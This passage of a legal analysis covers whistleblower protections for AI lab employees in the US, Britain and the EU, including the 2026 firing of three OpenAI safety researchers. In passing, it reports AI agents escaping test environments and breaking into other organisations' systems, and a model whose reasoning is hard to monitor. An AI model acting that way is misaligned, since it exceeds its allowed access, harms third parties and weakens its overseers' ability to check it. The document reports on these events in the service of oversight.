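Illinois has both a general whistleblower law and an AI law that protects whistleblowers. The general law covers employees who report substantial and specific dangers to the public, so it should also protect the tester. The state added the AI law, SB 315, in 2026, and it closely follows California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison describes similar rules against retaliation, a duty to notify covered employees of their rights, and an anonymous internal channel. SB 315's definition of catastrophic risk also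 largely matches California's, so the older, broader law would protect her better.

These laws weaken the argument that a lower threshold would be unworkable. AI companies with staff in New York already live with one.

### What happened to the federal proposals

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a House bill matching S. 1792 on 15 May 2025. Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) records its referral to the Education and Workforce Committee and no progress after that day.

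In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The result for the tester would be the same as under S. 1792. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress passes the defence bill almost every year. POGO (2026), a group that monitors the US government, has since described the bill as almost done. There appears to be no public record of the Senate adopting the amendment.

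Also in June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment, before formally introducing it. Its whistleblower section covered only people who report violations of federal law. It would not protect the tester, because her company has broken no federal law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this a serious defect and says the section adds little, since state laws already protect such reports. He also says Trahan's office had signalled it might fix the problem.

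The sponsors introduced their next bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as part of the same wider framework. The bill would create federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but none of the nine sections in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) deals with whistleblowers. Obernolte may be leaving that to the separate bill he had already introduced, which has barely moved.

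LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

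### Would federal law displace SB 53?

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. AI companies have wanted this for years because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) that December, whistleblower groups urged Congress to pass S. 1792 but insisted that its protections "must never be traded for preemption".

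The June draft proposed something close to that trade. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, section 121 would have put a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It exempted laws of general application, so section 1102.5 would have survived. It was less clear whether SB 53's whistleblower rules would have. They regulate contracts and dismissals, not the training of models, so a judge could have let them stand. But a document from Trahan's office, quoted in a news story on ArcaMax, said California's frontier safety law would be "federalized" and included whistleblower protection among the standards that belong at the federal level.

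If a judge had followed that document, the draft would have removed protection for covered employees in California who reported catastrophic dangers that broke no law. They would have gained only federal protection for reporting lawbreaking, which state law already gave them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) is less of a threat to these rules. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. It defines transparency as disclosure "by a developer", and incident reporting in the same way. When an employee writes to the attorney general, the developer isn't disclosing anything, so SB 53's protection for the employee should survive. Companies might still challenge that protection, because Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause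 is aimed at state laws such as SB 53.

SB 53's transparency duties probably would not survive, in which case a covered employee could no longer base a report on a breach of them. The rest of SB 53 could remain in force, since the act provides that the other parts still apply if one is invalidated. Under section 1102.5, the employee could also report a breach of the new federal rules. Unlike the June draft, section 9 has no three-year limit.

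All this was unsettled in December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the industry was still arguing for a single national rulebook while Congress considered a minimum standard that states could exceed. Such a standard would leave SB 53 in place wherever it is stricter. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the Democrats' midterm gains could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

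| | Status in December 2026 | Who could use it | Does it protect a report that a legal model could help kill 20 people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees responsible for serious safety risks | Only if she reasonably believes the danger passes the threshold and fits the list |
| New York's section 740 | In force | Current and former employees, many contractors | Yes, usually after telling the employer |
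| Illinois's general whistleblower law | In force | Employees | Yes |
| S. 1792 and the defence bill amendment | Not law | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if the company failed to respond properly |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Employees | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Not law | Nobody; it has no whistleblower section | No |

### How narrow should the protection be?

The main reason to draft these laws narrowly is to protect trade secrets, which Bullock and Arnold also stress. Narrow drafting also helps politically, because a rule that only forbids retaliation places little burden on an honest company. They note that SB 53 won favourable comments from people who usually oppose AI regulation, such as the investor Martin Casado. Under a broader law, an attorney general's office with few AI specialists might also struggle to find the serious warnings among hundreds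 of vague ones.

These are good reasons to require a specific danger and to limit who may receive the secrets, but much weaker reasons for SB 53's other limits. The attorney general can keep a report confidential whether it comes from a safety tester or from the engineer who saw the result on a message board, so the engineer's report puts the company's secrets at no greater risk. The 50-casualty threshold doesn't protect secrets either. It might reduce the number of reports, but asking for evidence of a specific danger would do that without excluding dangers that could kill 20 people.

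Even with a lower threshold, most of these protections would help only after someone has spoken and the company has punished her. Before speaking, she has to decide whether her job makes her a covered employee and whether the danger is large enough to qualify. If she hires a lawyer to help, she will probably have to pay for it herself. If the company then punishes her, she could wait six months for the Labor Department under S. 1792 before she can go to court. The prospect of a strong lawsuit is unlikely to reassure people who already obey clauses that nobody is enforcing.

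SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or in writing at least once a year. But it does not require them to notify people who have already left, who are the most likely to have signed an exit agreement that seems to forbid any report.

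## Reports under British and European law

British law protects a worker who reports a danger to even one person, whether or not anyone has broken a rule, and it voids any contract term that would stop her. A London researcher with the nerve-agent result therefore doesn't have to show how many people could be harmed, as a tester in California does. But Britain has no AI regulator for her to tell. The European Union has one, but its whistleblower law mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

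### What section 43J does to a clause

The rules for England, Wales and Scotland are in Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996. Section 43J, reproduced in *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024), makes a term "void in so far as it purports to preclude" a worker from making a protected disclosure. It covers any agreement between a worker and her employer, including the contract she signs on joining and any settlement she signs on leaving.

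Section 43J voids a clause only "in so far as" it forbids protected disclosures, so a judge would leave the rest of Google DeepMind's lifetime non-disparagement clause in force. If Google sued a former researcher over a report, she would raise the section as her defence. The section sets no fine for a company that leaves a misleading clause in its contracts, and the company doesn't have to tell staff about the exception. The lawyers who draft these terms face more risk, because the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales has warned them against NDAs that seem to forbid protected disclosures.

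### What a worker can report

The worker must reasonably believe that the information she discloses tends to show a problem on the Act's list and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The list includes crimes, breaches of legal obligations, environmental damage and deliberate concealment. It also includes danger to "the health or safety of any individual", which need not involve a breach of the law.

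The danger must already exist or be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about a suspected breach of the law, an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. Few researchers could say that a nerve-agent attack is more probable than not. But the Act refers to people being endangered, not hurt, so a researcher could argue that releasing the model endangers people even if no one ever attacks them. No tribunal appears to have ruled on this argument for an AI model.

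A disclosure can concern a danger in any country or a breach of any country's law, so a researcher in London can report a decision that Google made in California. She loses protection if making the disclosure is itself a crime, which could affect someone who works on classified government contracts.

Opinions are harder to protect than factual reports. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal required a protected disclosure to contain enough specific facts to tend to show the wrongdoing. A former employee who says only that Google releases models too fast would probably not meet that standard, but she probably would if she said that Google released a particular model two days after it failed a particular safety test.

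The Act protects many more people than California's SB 53. It covers employees, agency staff, trainees and many freelancers, whatever their jobs involve, so an engineer who sees a test result on a message board has the same rights as the person who ran the test. In *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013), an appeal tribunal accepted that a person can make a protected disclosure after leaving the job.

The Act does not cover most job applicants. If another AI company refuses to hire a researcher because she once reported Google, she may have no whistleblowing claim against that company. Protect, a whistleblowing charity, intervened in the 2025 Court of Appeal case *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* and called this exclusion a serious gap. BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform* lists a wider definition of "worker" among the changes suggested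 in a government-commissioned review in 2025.

### Employer, regulator or newspaper

A worker who tells her employer, or tells a lawyer to get advice, has nothing further to prove. But an internal report may achieve little. Of the people who contacted Protect in 2025, 38 per cent said their concerns had been ignored, and 71 per cent reported victimisation, dismissal, suspension or forced resignation. These figures probably overstate how often reports go badly, because people whose employers respond well have less reason to call a helpline.

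To report to a "prescribed person", a body the government has named for certain subjects, she must also reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true and that the subject is within that body's remit. She doesn't have to tell her employer first.

The test is much harder for a newspaper, a safety group or anyone else. She must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, she must not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. One of these conditions must also apply:

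- She reasonably believes her employer will punish her if she reports to it or to a prescribed person.
- There is no prescribed person for the problem, and she reasonably believes that evidence is likely to be concealed or destroyed if she tells her employer.
- She has already reported substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed person.

To decide whether a worker's disclosure was reasonable, a tribunal considers whom she told, how serious the problem is, whether it is continuing, and what her employer did about any earlier report. The rules don't protect disclosures made for personal gain, so a worker who sells her story could lose her case. If Sarah Wynn-Williams had relied on these rules for her Facebook memoir, Meta would surely have pointed to her book earnings.

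A worker does not have to meet the three conditions if the problem is "exceptionally serious". The Act doesn't define the phrase, and the official guidance, *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, leaves it to a tribunal or court to decide case by case. A widely available model that can help make a nerve agent would probably qualify. The disclosure must still be reasonable, and the tribunal must consider who received it. A researcher who told an experienced reporter that the model had failed a test would have a much better case than one who posted the model's instructions online.

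### Which regulator could take a report about an AI model?

In November 2025, the government's list of prescribed persons, *Whistleblowing*, included no AI regulator. It also omitted the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release and would be by far the best placed to understand the nerve-agent result. The Institute describes itself as a research organisation within a government department. A further order took effect on 2 June 2026. The Security Industry Authority's *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026) announces the addition of one body, the Authority itself, which regulates private security firms. Nothing suggests that the order also added the Institute.

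Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework* found no specific prescribed person for technology as a whole, and reported that people struggle to work out whom to contact. Public administration, health and financial services account for 96 per cent of the qualifying disclosures that prescribed persons receive.

The Health and Safety Executive is probably the closest fit for the nerve-agent result, since its remit includes public safety "in connection with the activities of persons at work". Read literally, that covers training and releasing a model, although the agency is better known for inspecting factories and building sites. Local councils have a similar remit and usually enforce health and safety law in offices, so the right authority for a researcher with a chemical weapons concern at Google's King's Cross offices might be Camden Council. She needs only a reasonable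 belief that she has chosen the right body, so she shouldn't lose protection if she honestly mistakes one for the other.

Other bodies would suit other concerns. The Information Commissioner handles data protection. ITPro's *Reports* says the Commissioner's office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 after their AI agents escaped from test environments and reached other organisations' systems. Ofcom covers services regulated under the Online Safety Act, and the Competition and Markets Authority covers harm to consumers.

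A member of Parliament may be more useful than any of them. MPs are prescribed for every subject on the list, so a researcher could take an MP any concern she could take to the Health and Safety Executive.

A researcher who wants to report a safety concern to the AI Security Institute has to meet the same legal test as if she were going to a newspaper. Her safest course is to tell Google first and go to the Institute if Google does nothing. A tribunal would probably find it reasonable to confide in the Institute because it is a government body that already handles sensitive test results.

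Google could give its British staff protected access to the Institute without waiting for Parliament, by adding a sentence to its whistleblowing policy. If an employer authorises a procedure for reporting to an outsider, the Act treats a report made under it as a report to the employer, which has the easiest test for protection. The government could give staff at every company similar protection by putting the Institute on the list.

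### A London researcher with a lifetime clause

Suppose a researcher has left Google DeepMind and her contract still forbids her to criticise the company. Google has told British staff that it won't enforce the clause against former employees, but she wants to know what the law would let her say if Google decided to enforce it.

| What she says | To whom | Does section 43J protect her? |
|---|---|---|
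| Google released a model that gave working nerve-agent advice in a test | Google's managers or her own lawyer | Yes |
| The same | The Health and Safety Executive or an MP | Probably, if she reasonably believes it is substantially true and within the remit |
| The same | The AI Security Institute | Probably, if she told Google first |
| The same | A newspaper | Only if she meets the harder test, which she can't be sure of in advance |
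| Google broke a voluntary promise to test a model | A newspaper | Only if she also has information about a danger or another problem on the list, and meets the harder test |
| Google's published safety policy is too weak | A newspaper | Probably not |

She should also be careful about what she adds to a protected report. If she gives a newspaper the test result and also calls Google's managers reckless, section 43J might protect only the test result.

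Sofia Liguori's case is less clear. Newspapers had already covered the military contracts she objected to, but under the Act a person can "disclose" something the listener already knows by drawing attention to it. She could argue that Google's cloud services were endangering people in Gaza. Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, reports that Liguori wrote to her immediate colleagues about the issue in August 2025 and later failed to persuade executives to end Google's role. Writing to colleagues might not count as reporting to her employer, but appealing to executives could. She would still have to show that her public statements contained enough information and that making them was reasonable. Section 43J is much less likely to protect a general view that Google shouldn't work for armed forces.

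English judges can also refuse to enforce a confidentiality clause when disclosure is in the public interest. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans*, former employees of a breathalyser manufacturer gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the device's accuracy. The Court of Appeal let the newspaper publish, even though the company had not broken the law. The precedent would help defend the leak of a safety test, but it concerned confidential information, so it doesn't settle whether a company can enforce a ban on criticism.

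Google would also find it harder to get an emergency order from an English court than Meta did from its arbitrator. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a judge normally can't stop publication before trial unless the company is likely to win.

### The new limits on NDAs stop at harassment and discrimination

The Employment Rights Act 2025 changed the law on whistleblowing and NDAs, but neither change helps someone with a concern about an AI model. Since 6 April 2026, the list of problems a worker can report has included sexual harassment. According to the government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*, workers previously had to report it under another heading.

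The change to NDAs is more radical. A new section 202A will void any term that stops a worker from making allegations or disclosures about harassment or discrimination, including about how the employer responded. Unlike section 43J, it covers allegations as well as information. In *Employment Rights Act 2025*, Crossland Solicitors expects the section to take effect in 2027, with exceptions for certain agreements, and says it won't apply to existing ones. It therefore wouldn't cover DeepMind's current contracts, even for complaints about harassment.

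Parliament could write a similar section for serious dangers to the public. It would have to take account of trade secrets and dangerous technical details, which seldom arise in harassment cases. ITPro reported in August 2026 that Britain's approach to AI was still voluntary, though ministers were considering regulation.

### The European directive

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the EU's whistleblower law, sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as financial services, product safety and data protection. It doesn't apply in Britain, which left the EU before governments had to implement it. Member states must meet these standards through their own laws, so a researcher in OpenAI's Dublin office would rely on Irish law. National laws can go further, and Ireland's also protects reports of danger to any individual, much as Britain's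 does.

The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, former staff and job applicants. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true when she reported it and that it concerned a breach within the directive's scope. She can report to a public authority without telling her employer. Her motives are irrelevant, so a book contract wouldn't in itself disqualify her from protection, unlike in Britain.

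A whistleblower must normally report to an authority before going public. If the authority hasn't taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases, she can speak to the press. She can go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also do so if reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation, or if it is unlikely to deal with the breach, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

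| | Going public in Britain | Going public under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful but dangerous conduct | Covered | Generally not covered, unless national law goes further |
| Usual first step | Tell the employer or a prescribed person | Tell an authority, then wait three to six months |
| When she can skip that step | An exceptionally serious problem, or a well-founded fear of punishment or lost evidence | An imminent or obvious danger, or a report to the authority that would be risky or futile |
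| Personal gain | Disqualifies her | Irrelevant |
| General test of reasonableness | Yes | No |

A person who meets these conditions isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality clause, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The immunity extends to claims for defamation and for disclosing trade secrets. It is wider than the American immunity for trade secrets because it can cover a disclosure to a newspaper. It doesn't excuse a crime she committed to get the information, such as hacking.

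Article 24, in *Chapter VI Protection Measures* (2020), bars companies from waiving or limiting these rights through "any agreement, policy, form or condition" of employment. The ban covers arbitration agreements signed before a dispute begins. Governments must also penalise companies that obstruct reports or bring vexatious lawsuits against whistleblowers. A company that used a clause to harass a whistleblower could therefore be penalised as well as lose its case. But as in Britain, the law doesn't protect mere criticism of a lawful safety policy.

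### Article 87 and the AI Office

Until August 2026, the directive didn't automatically protect reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. The law firm Kinstellar pointed out that some reports about AI were already protected because they also concerned consumer protection, product safety or data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the directive to all reports of breaches of the Act.

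eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this protection. In July the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly to delay duties for high-risk AI systems. It does not appear to have postponed Article 87. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, also began on 2 August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

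Under those rules, companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which can include help with chemical weapons. The definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths. If a researcher knew that her company had released the nerve-agent model without addressing the test result, she could reasonably believe the company had broken the Act, even if the model could help kill only 20 people.

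She might have more difficulty if the company used the model only internally. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still exempts models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company might claim that this covers a model that only helps its own researchers. That claim would be debatable if the model was meant to help build commercial products, but she would have to consider it before relying on Article 87.

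The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has its own reporting channel. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* invites reports from people "professionally connected" to the providers the office supervises. They can write anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. A separate complaints tool, open to everyone, requires a name and contact details. eucrim reports that the AI Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days, to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

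AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says the AI Office can assess a concern reported through the channel even if it doesn't amount to a violation. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore get a helpful reply from the Office but no protection under Article 87 if her employer finds out.

She may also not know when she can take a report to the press. Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", discussions with the company about how it is complying. If the Office has only held such talks after three months, she has to guess whether a judge would consider them appropriate action. If they were, she has no right to go public on the ground that the Office failed to act.

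### Staff outside the Union

A researcher in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, because the office invites reports from people connected to a company, wherever they work. But European law probably won't protect her from being fired. Although the directive doesn't explicitly exclude people abroad, it works through the laws and courts of EU countries, which normally have little power over a dismissal in California. Someone who regularly works from Paris for an American company is much better protected, because a choice of American law in her employment contract generally can't remove the mandatory protections of the country where she works.

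American law would give the San Francisco researcher limited help. Section 1102.5 doesn't cover a report that concerns only a breach of EU law, and SB 53 doesn't list the AI Office among its recipients. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, compares the EU's position to that of American regulators, which accept tips from abroad but have limited power to protect the people who send them (Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*). In 2014, for example, a US appeals court refused to apply the Dodd-Frank Act's rule against retaliation to a Siemens employee in China.

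A London researcher has a better claim to protection than her American colleague. British law lets her report breaches of foreign law, so a suspected violation of the EU's AI Act qualifies. The AI Office isn't a prescribed person, so she would have to meet the harder test, which would be easiest if she told Google first. If she met it, section 43J would override her lifetime clause for that report.

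The San Francisco researcher's main protection is that she can use the tool anonymously. If she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic, she could send the same facts to California's attorney general. SB 53 would protect her for that report, but the company could still try to punish her for her report to Brussels.

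## Speaking to journalists, outside safety groups and the public

An American researcher has very little legal protection if she takes a company's secrets to a reporter or an outside safety group. British and European law would let her go public under certain conditions, but most American whistleblower laws protect only reports to particular recipients, which don't include newspapers. Even staff whose jobs involve talking to outsiders can get into trouble. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers over their handling of information. One of them says the company objected to how he had communicated with an evaluator it had invited in.

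### Where American protection runs out

If the researcher gives the nerve-agent result to a newspaper, she can't rely on section 1102.5, SB 53, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act or the immunity for trade secrets, even if the company broke the law.

An employee can also lose her job without breaking any promise. In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss someone for any reason that no law forbids, so a company can fire her for giving an interview that contained no secrets.

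Congress has protected disclosures to the press before, but those protections were for federal employees. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that his agency planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save money. The agency later fired him. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the federal whistleblower law could cover his disclosure, because no statute specifically prohibited it. A scientist at a government AI testing centre might rely on the same law, although a separate statute makes it a crime for officials to reveal companies' trade secrets.

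A journalist can try to keep a source's name secret. In 2006 a California appeals court stopped Apple from finding out who had leaked details of an unreleased product to two news websites, partly because the state's shield law protects reporters who refuse to name their sources. A safety group might not count as a news publisher, so it may be unable to legally refuse to identify an employee who confides in it. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small group called the Midas Project, said in 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed it for its communications about the company's restructuring, including those with former employees.

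### How OpenAI came to fire three safety researchers

After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, got six days of access. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

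Both men also studied whether people can follow a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff check it for signs of deception or rule-breaking. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor this way. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a technique behind Astra. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak of its designs and searched for the source.

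That month OpenAI's security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team, and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. California generally bars employers from asking to see personal messages but makes an exception for misconduct investigations, which OpenAI could presumably cite. The security team found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

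OpenAI fired all three on 1 October, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

### The denial and OpenAI's reply

A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it, they deny leaking to The Information and say they don't believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them.

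The company responded on X the next morning, saying a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not describe any particular act.

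The researchers have been more specific, in the letter and in their own posts.

| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |
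| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | His managers knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |

The public doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers shared. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure, while the Journal reported that OpenAI suspected details of model designs had gone to Greenblatt. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

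Both sides could honestly disagree, because a confidentiality rule has to define what is confidential and who may receive it. Balesni thought a document was safe to share once he had removed the sensitive parts, but a security team might think the remaining text revealed too much. The disappearing messages don't settle the matter either, because people who leak secrets use that setting, but so do many people who care about privacy. Once the messages are gone, OpenAI can't show what they contained and the researchers can't easily clear themselves.

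OpenAI could publish the policy it says they broke, though it may have good reasons not to publish the evidence, which could contain secrets. The company calls its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues say it was still writing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. Staff need to know which is true, because someone could be fired in October for a message to METR that would have been part of his job in August.

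OpenAI had fired a researcher in similar circumstances in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to the Free Press Journal, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

OpenAI's old exit agreement would have forbidden much of the 2026 letter, including the complaint that the dismissals had made remaining staff afraid to speak. The letter also asks OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors and to set out how employees may deal with them, and neither request depends on a trade secret.

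### What Congress and regulators did

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the dismissals outrageous when the news broke and said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman. Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and sent 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside groups.

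The letter also describes a warning that had stayed inside the company. Citing the New York Times, it says that months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar in August without mentioning the warning. In late October, OpenAI said that its new monitors, when run on records of the breach, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. If so, better monitoring might have made a real difference.

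Casar's group gave OpenAI until 13 November to reply. No reply from OpenAI or lawsuit by the three researchers appears to be public. A letter from members of Congress can embarrass a company, but unlike a subpoena, it doesn't compel an answer.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena around the time of the dismissals, and the Federal Trade Commission began investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan describes both as inquiries into AI incidents and safety, not into the dismissals. They still matter to OpenAI's staff, because a covered employee who reports a serious danger to Bonta under SB 53 will reach an official who is already asking the company about safety.

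### Should the law protect disclosures to safety groups?

Charlie Bullock of LawAI declined to take a side on the dismissals until more facts came out. He said California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or people inside their company, but he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock and Arnold had earlier defended a similar limit in S. 1792 as a way to protect trade secrets.

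Alex Turner (a former Google DeepMind researcher), Amber Scorah (who helps technology whistleblowers) and Karl Koch argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that outsiders can't check AI companies if the companies can decide which facts outsiders see. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman called employee-like access for independent evaluators a great idea. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later, OpenAI fired its technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator.

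They also point to OpenAI's record of disclosing incidents. The company disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The public learned from outside investigators that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki.

Bullock is probably right about current law. The three might have a claim if they first reported a catastrophic risk or a legal violation inside OpenAI and that report contributed to their dismissal. Korbak and Balesni did the kind of work that SB 53 covers. But none of the three has publicly described a report that clearly meets the law's conditions, and a general campaign for monitorable models may not meet them.

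Bullock's objection is strong against legally protecting disclosures to any organisation that calls itself a safety group, since anyone can start one and a rival company could fund it. The objection is much weaker for an evaluator that has good security, has promised to keep secrets and already works with the developer. A legislature could name a few such organisations, limit protection to evidence of serious danger, and exclude model weights. An employee could then correct a misleading account that her managers had given to an auditor. At present, an auditor hears about such a problem only if the company allows it or an employee takes the risk alone.

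### The case for confidentiality

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and can often retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't get the copy back. Companies have reason to worry about their own staff as well as hackers. Weeks before details of the Signal chats emerged, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room that executives used, according to the Free Press Journal. The accusation is unrelated to the three researchers, but it helps explain why the company was nervous.

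Confidentiality agreements also help a company show that it has taken the reasonable steps trade secret law requires. A company that let staff discuss its training methods with anyone could lose the right to sue a competitor for using them.

Some safety findings are dangerous to make public. Anyone who gets the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards can repeat the nerve-agent test for their own purposes.

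Leaks about model design can also harm safety. The best evidence comes from Korbak and colleagues, the researchers OpenAI fired, who say the article about Astra undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to designs that people can't monitor. They don't explain how, but a rival company that learns a design improves performance has a reason to copy it, even if it makes models harder to monitor.

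Confidentiality also helps people inside a company argue honestly. An engineer who thinks a model isn't ready should be able to write that in a memo without worrying about how it will look in a newspaper. If such memos leak often, managers may stop asking for them or consult fewer safety staff about a release. Outside evaluators such as METR also depend on confidentiality, because a company that suspects them of passing on secrets will give them less access next time.

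These reasons justify strict rules about weights, unpublished methods and instructions for causing harm, but they don't justify a non-disparagement clause at all. They are much less persuasive for keeping secret an AI system's attack on someone else's computers. The victim can reveal the attack without exposing anything about how the model works, and other potential victims need to know about it.

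### Which law reaches which statement

Three kinds of legal claim can follow a public statement, and they cover different things.

| Statement to a newspaper | Non-disparagement clause | Confidentiality clause | Trade secret law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The company's published safety policy is weak" | Yes | No | No |
| "I no longer trust its leaders" | Yes | No, if it reveals no inside facts | No |
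| "It skipped a test it had promised to run", known only to staff | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| "Its unreleased model gave working nerve-agent advice" | Probably | Yes | Perhaps |
| A description of an unpublished training method | Only if critical | Yes | Yes |

It is unclear whether a failed safety test would count as a trade secret. A company would have to show that the result was valuable because others didn't know it. Competitors might learn something from a detailed evaluation, but disclosing only that the model failed would mostly embarrass the company.

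Trade secret law can also apply to people who never signed an agreement. A safety group that knowingly accepts stolen secrets may be sued. Deliberately stealing a trade secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner is a federal crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years.

American judges have differed on whether to block publication of confidential company material. In 1999 a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop Robert Lane from posting internal Ford documents on his website, although he had got them from people who owed Ford confidentiality, because the judge regarded the ban as a prior restraint on speech. In 2003 California's Supreme Court was more willing to restrain a man who had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs, because the program conveyed technical information and added little to public debate. On that reasoning, a newspaper would have a much better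 defence for reporting a failed safety test than for printing a company's training code.

### What federal labour law adds

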